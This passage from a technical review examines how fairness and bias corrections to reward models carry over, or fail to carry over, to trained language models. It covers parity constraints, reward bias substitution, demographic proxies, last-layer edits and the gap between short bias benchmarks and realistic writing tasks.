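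To save computation, the method compares each group with one reference group instead of comparing every pair. With 60 groups, this takes 59 comparisons instead of 1,770. The guarantee is looser, however, because a limit of 0.02 on each group's difference from the reference group still allows two other groups to differ from each other by 0.04.

Choi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the finished reward can exceed the tolerances. The excess shrinks with more rounds of training and more data from the smallest group, but halving the part due to limited data takes four times as many pairs. The proof relies on convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack, so the limit is only a guide for a real reward model. A developer can check the gaps directly on held-out data.

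### Results on stereotypes and toxicity

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models, and tested them on BBQ. The table shows results for ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. A positive bias score means that wrong answers lean towards stereotypes, and a score of zero means that they don't.

| Language model | Measure | Original model | Probability parity | Equalised odds | Conditional parity |
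|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Bias | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy | 63.91% | 63.20% | 63.72% | 62.86% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Bias | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Accuracy | 42.14% | 46.55% | 44.01% | 45.92% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Bias | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 58.97% | 59.18% | 57.66% | 58.91% |

Under probability parity, Gemma's bias score fell by more than half while its accuracy fell by less than one point. Bias fell in all nine comparisons, but it fell least under equalised odds, perhaps because the version tested does not compare how often the reward is right for each group.

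These figures come from using the corrected reward to choose among answers, not from training a language model on it. For BBQ, the reward model scored the answer options and the researchers took the highest-scoring one. In a second test, on prompts that mention many kinds of people, the language model wrote ten answers and the reward model picked one. With Gemma, the chosen answers were 19% to 46% as toxic as answers sampled directly, but with the other two models they were at least 90% as toxic. Equalised odds did best on toxicity with Gemma and worst on BBQ, so the choice of constraint depends on which harm a developer tests for.

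The BBQ comparison also lacks an important control, a reward model trained on the same PRISM data without the constraint. Its baseline is the original language model, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data or from letting a reward model choose the answers. Only a separate test on American census data isolates the constraint's effect. That test involved predicting whether a person had a job, and the constraint cut the parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy.

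### Whether a fairer reward gives a fairer model

Choi and colleagues give a theorem connecting the reward to the trained model. It concerns two language models trained from the same starting point with the same $\beta$, one on an ordinary reward and the other on a reward that satisfies their constraint. By the theorem, the second model will treat groups no more unequally than the first, apart from a small margin.

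The proof starts from the formula for the optimal trained model, in which a larger reward gap between two answers produces a larger gap between their probabilities. This is correct for two answers to one prompt. The proof's next step is the claim that differences between groups in the trained model's behaviour must rise and fall with differences between groups in the reward. This does not follow, because the constraint compares how well the reward predicts each group's choices, whatever those choices are.

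Suppose judges in group A always prefer detailed answers and judges in group B always prefer simple ones. One reward scores each group's preferred answer 1 point higher, so it assigns a probability of 0.731 to the judges' choices in both groups. Another reward, trained mostly on group A's choices, scores detailed answers 1 point higher for everyone. The starting model is equally likely to write a detailed or a simple answer for either group, and $\beta = 1$.

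| Reward | Probability of judges' choices, A | Probability of judges' choices, B | Detailed answers to A | Detailed answers to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies parity | 0.731 | 0.731 | 73% | 27% |
| Violates parity | 0.731 | 0.269 | 73% | 73% |

The reward that satisfies parity produces a 46-point gap in how often the two groups get detailed answers, while the one that violates parity produces no gap.

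A defender of the theorem could reply that the first model is the fairer one, since each group gets the answer it prefers 73% of the time. If that is what fairness in the trained model means, the theorem holds in this example. Whether it is the right meaning depends on why group B prefers short answers. The group may simply like them, or its judges may have learned to expect less.

Even on this reading, the result depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reward gives group A's choices a probability of 0.731 on every pair, but gives group B's choices 0.5 on half the pairs and 0.962 on the rest, so that both groups average 0.731. At $\beta = 1$, both groups get their preferred answer 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, group A gets it 88% of the time and group B only 75%, because lowering $\beta$ favours high-reward answers more strongly but has no effect on pairs where both answers have the same reward.

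Whether correcting the reward is enough also depends on the starting model. Suppose both groups prefer detailed answers, but the starting model writes them 50% of the time for group A and 27% of the time for group B. A reward that favours detail by 1 point for both groups satisfies parity, and at $\beta = 1$ it raises these rates to 73% and 50%. The reward would have to favour detail by 2 points for group B to raise that group's rate to 73% as well. This would remove the gap in treatment but violate parity by 0.15.

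Choi and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty limits the damage in the trained model, because the gap between groups can grow by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. In the example with detailed and simple answers, $D$ is 0.11, so the limit is 47 points, and the actual gap is 46. Once $D$ reaches 0.5, the limit is 100 points and no longer restricts the gap. A 400-word answer reaches that level with an average divergence of 0.00125 per word.

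The limit can also fail for a small group, because $D$ is an average over all prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts come from group B, and training changes that group's answers from an even split to always detailed but doesn't change anyone else's. $D$ is then only 0.007, which would allow a gap of up to 12 points, although the real gap is 50. This matters in practice because protected groups are often small minorities of a system's users.

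A corrected reward may still help in most cases. In the image generators described earlier, removing demographic information from the reward restored most of the lost diversity. But the theorem is not a substitute for testing the trained model.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to relying on the reward. They argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a reward can push training towards another. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are related, and each carries some information about quality. When a developer removes the reward for one, the trained model can still raise its score through the others.

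Correcting a reward for length can also change other behavior. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. They compared no penalty with two strengths of penalty and ran each setting four times. From no penalty to the stronger one, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who used only that test would have seen no harm from the penalty.

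Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. The likely reason, according to Lamparth and colleagues, is that expressions of doubt often lengthen an answer, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. Flattery, the other bias they tracked, did not change significantly.

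They then sort the possible results of a correction by what happens to the trained model.

| Quality of the trained model's answers | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Their main theorem concerns tests on fixed data, meaning answers collected in advance. They construct four cases in which every score on the fixed data is identical, including the true quality of each answer, but the trained models end in different cells of the table: success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. The cases differ only in the starting model, which is not involved in a test that scores existing answers.

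For example, in the same kind of setting with $\beta = 1$, suppose a reward gives 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 1 point for each standard deviation of confidence. Both features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers. In one starting model, longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. Training on the full reward raises this model's average confidence by 0.5 standard deviations, because rewarding length also favours less confident answers. If the developer corrects the reward by removing the length bonus, average confidence rises by 1 standard deviation instead. In another starting model, length and confidence are unrelated, so the correction doesn't affect average confidence, which rises by 1 standard deviation either way.

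A companion theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring both quality and the other unwanted features in the trained model's answers. This is less surprising, since those measurements define the outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues still make a useful recommendation, which is to try a corrected reward with at least two different starting models and to report changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as quality.

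They also retested a published method that removes the relationship between reward and length. With all prompts pooled, the average correlation across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model that picks the best of 64 answers compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts on a set of maths problems, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and accuracy with one reward model fell by 3.6 points. The method had mostly removed differences between prompts, which don't affect which answer is picked. A fairness correction that equalises average scores across groups' prompts could fail in the same way.

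Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, answer quality got worse in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the survey's own retests. Another twelve, including the causal reward modelling of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, reported that the trained model improved but did not measure enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining thirteen, including the kernel method of Ye and colleagues, did not isolate or measure the effect on the trained model's quality.

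So none of the 30 reported enough to establish success by this standard, but this doesn't show that the methods fail. The standard is demanding because researchers must name every unwanted feature in advance. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a complete report would rule out substitution only among the features measured.

### Removing a name but not its proxies

Lamparth and colleagues did not test race, gender or any other protected attribute. One of the 30 works they surveyed deals with stereotypes, but it reports accuracy on bias benchmarks, not how the model's own writing changed. The claims below about demographic cues are therefore inferences from their argument.

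In the earlier example of 1,000 preference pairs, the answer containing a certain first name won 90% of the time, and the reward model learned a bonus of 2.2 for the name. The answers could also contain a proxy for the name, such as a neighbourhood where many people with that name live. One answer in each pair would mention the neighbourhood, and in 90% of pairs that answer would also contain the name. Because the neighbourhood would be related to winning only through the name, a reward model with both as inputs would learn the whole bonus for the name.

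Now the developer deletes the names from the data and retrains the reward model. The answer with the neighbourhood won in 82% of pairs ($0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$), so the reward model learns a bonus of $\ln(0.82/0.18)\approx 1.5$ for the neighbourhood. Swapping names in an answer doesn't change its reward, so a word-swap test on names finds no bias. Suppose half of a language model's answers initially include the name and half include the neighbourhood, with the two still matching 90% of the time. Training on the new reward at $\beta = 1$ raises the share of answers with the neighbourhood to 82%. The share with the name rises to 76% as a result, even though the reward no longer includes a bonus for the name. With the original reward, it would have risen to 90%, so the correction removed only about a third of the increase.

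If the developer subtracted the name bonus from the finished reward model instead of retraining, no bonus would remain, because the neighbourhood had none of its own. Real reward models are unlikely to put the whole bonus on one proxy, so a developer would have to measure the bonus on each proxy to know what remained after the subtraction.

The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether correcting the reward is enough. When Kumar and colleagues repaired a reward model, it lost one preference but gained another. The penalty used by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, however, also worked on some proxies that were not on its keyword lists.

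### Correcting several attributes together

If removing one bias strengthens another, a developer could try to remove several at once. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, do this by editing only the last layer of a reward model. That layer computes the score as $w\cdot h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the internal representation of the prompt and answer, and $w$ is a list of weights. For each attribute $a$, they find the direction $C_a$ in which $h$ tends to move as the attribute increases, and replace the weights by

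$$w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes that direction from the weights completely, while smaller values remove only part of it. For each attribute, the researchers choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a fixed amount.

The method then picks which edits to combine for each new collection of answers, based on how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change them. It doesn't need data on which answers people preferred. Picking edits separately for each collection helped, because the most useful edits varied between reward models and between tests.

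On three tests where style or other superficial qualities can mislead, the combined edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%, from 32.8% to 50.8%, and from 67.0% to 73.9%. The second test consists of pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so the edits brought the reward models from well below chance to about chance. Liu and colleagues also trained two language models with GRPO on an original and an edited reward, evidence of a kind that Choi and colleagues lack. Another language model judged the results.

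| Language model | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Needless length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None (starting model) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (starting model) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

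Models trained on the edited reward produced less padding and flattery than models trained on the original, with equal or better quality. The method was designed to remove these two biases, among others, so the table cannot show whether some other feature took their place.

The method's seven attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. All describe the answer, and none is demographic. Extending the method to a fact about the user would be harder. If $C_a$ reflects only that the prompt comes from a woman, the edit changes little more than the prompt offset. To affect training, the edit would have to use a direction for something like cautious advice given to a woman, while leaving alone the prompts where caution is right, such as when a pregnant user asks about a medicine.

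### Short tests and realistic use

The reason to judge the trained model is that its answers depend on the starting model, the training prompts and the strength of the KL penalty as well as on the reward. But a test of the trained model can also be misleading if it differs too much from what people use the model for.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short tests of gender bias with three longer writing tasks. One short test asked whom a pronoun referred to in a sentence about, for example, a physician and a secretary. The other two measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". For the writing tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers covered 40 occupations, collected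 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task, and counted pronouns to determine whether each text was about a man or a woman.

The short tests and the writing tasks use the same three measures. *Stereotype* is how much more often the gender matches the one more common in the job. *Skew* is the overall lean towards men or women. *Neutrality* is the average distance from an even split within each job. As with the pronoun tests of reward models, a model can have no skew and still follow the stereotype in every job.

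Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. But it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons on writing tasks (three measures on each of three tasks), while a model picked at random would average three. The results for four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM were similar. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced customer profiles.

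The study covers only seven older models, one kind of bias and two genders, and Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting real ones. It therefore can't show that short tests are always uninformative. The later published version, *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025), concludes that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for real-world bias.

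This is a problem for the results of Choi and colleagues. Lum and colleagues did not include BBQ in their comparison, but they name it as an example of a test far removed from real use, since people rarely ask a model to guess whether a boy or a girl is better at maths. A lower BBQ score for a reward model therefore means fairer treatment of users only if the improvement survives training and then appears in the tasks people bring to the model.

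It is equally a problem for anyone who judges only outputs, because no single test is enough. A developer would need separate tests for tutoring, medical questions, job applications and other uses, each with prompts like those users write and a view of what counts as harm in that setting.

### What testing only the outputs would miss

Developers can test outputs only after at least a short training run, and if the result is bad, they have to train again. Scoring a few thousand counterfactual pairs with the reward model needs no training run and can rule out a bad reward on the first day.

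Tests of a model's answers are also poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model insults a group in one answer out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one insult. Comparing groups takes more answers. If a fault appears in 2% of answers to one group and 1% of answers to another, a tester needs about 2,300 answers to each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 60 combinations of age, gender and race, a single task would require about 138,000 answers.

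A tester can write the insulting answer themselves and see how the reward model scores it, which can reveal a danger before it appears in the outputs. Suppose a reward gives a bonus of 1 to a kind of answer that the starting model writes once in 1,000 responses. A test of the starting model will probably miss it, but at $\beta = 0.2$ the optimal trained model writes such answers 13% of the time.

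When testers write the answers themselves, the reward may respond to something they didn't think to include. A model's outputs can reveal these responses. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, the paragraphs of commentary on race and gender appeared only because a model had been free to search for high scores.

Developers still have to find the cause of a bias. If a trained model gives women more cautious financial advice, the cause could be its original training text, the example answers it imitated, the reward, or the choice of training prompts. In the study of gender-diverse people by Ovalle and colleagues, most of the increase in negative text in one model came from imitation, before any preference training, so correcting the reward would have been the wrong fix. To test whether the reward is at fault, a developer can train the same starting model on the same prompts with the original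 reward and with a corrected one, and compare the answers. If the cautious advice disappears only with the corrected reward, the original reward was at fault. Filtering the advice out of the finished model leaves that reward in place, and the next model trained on it can learn to give the same advice.
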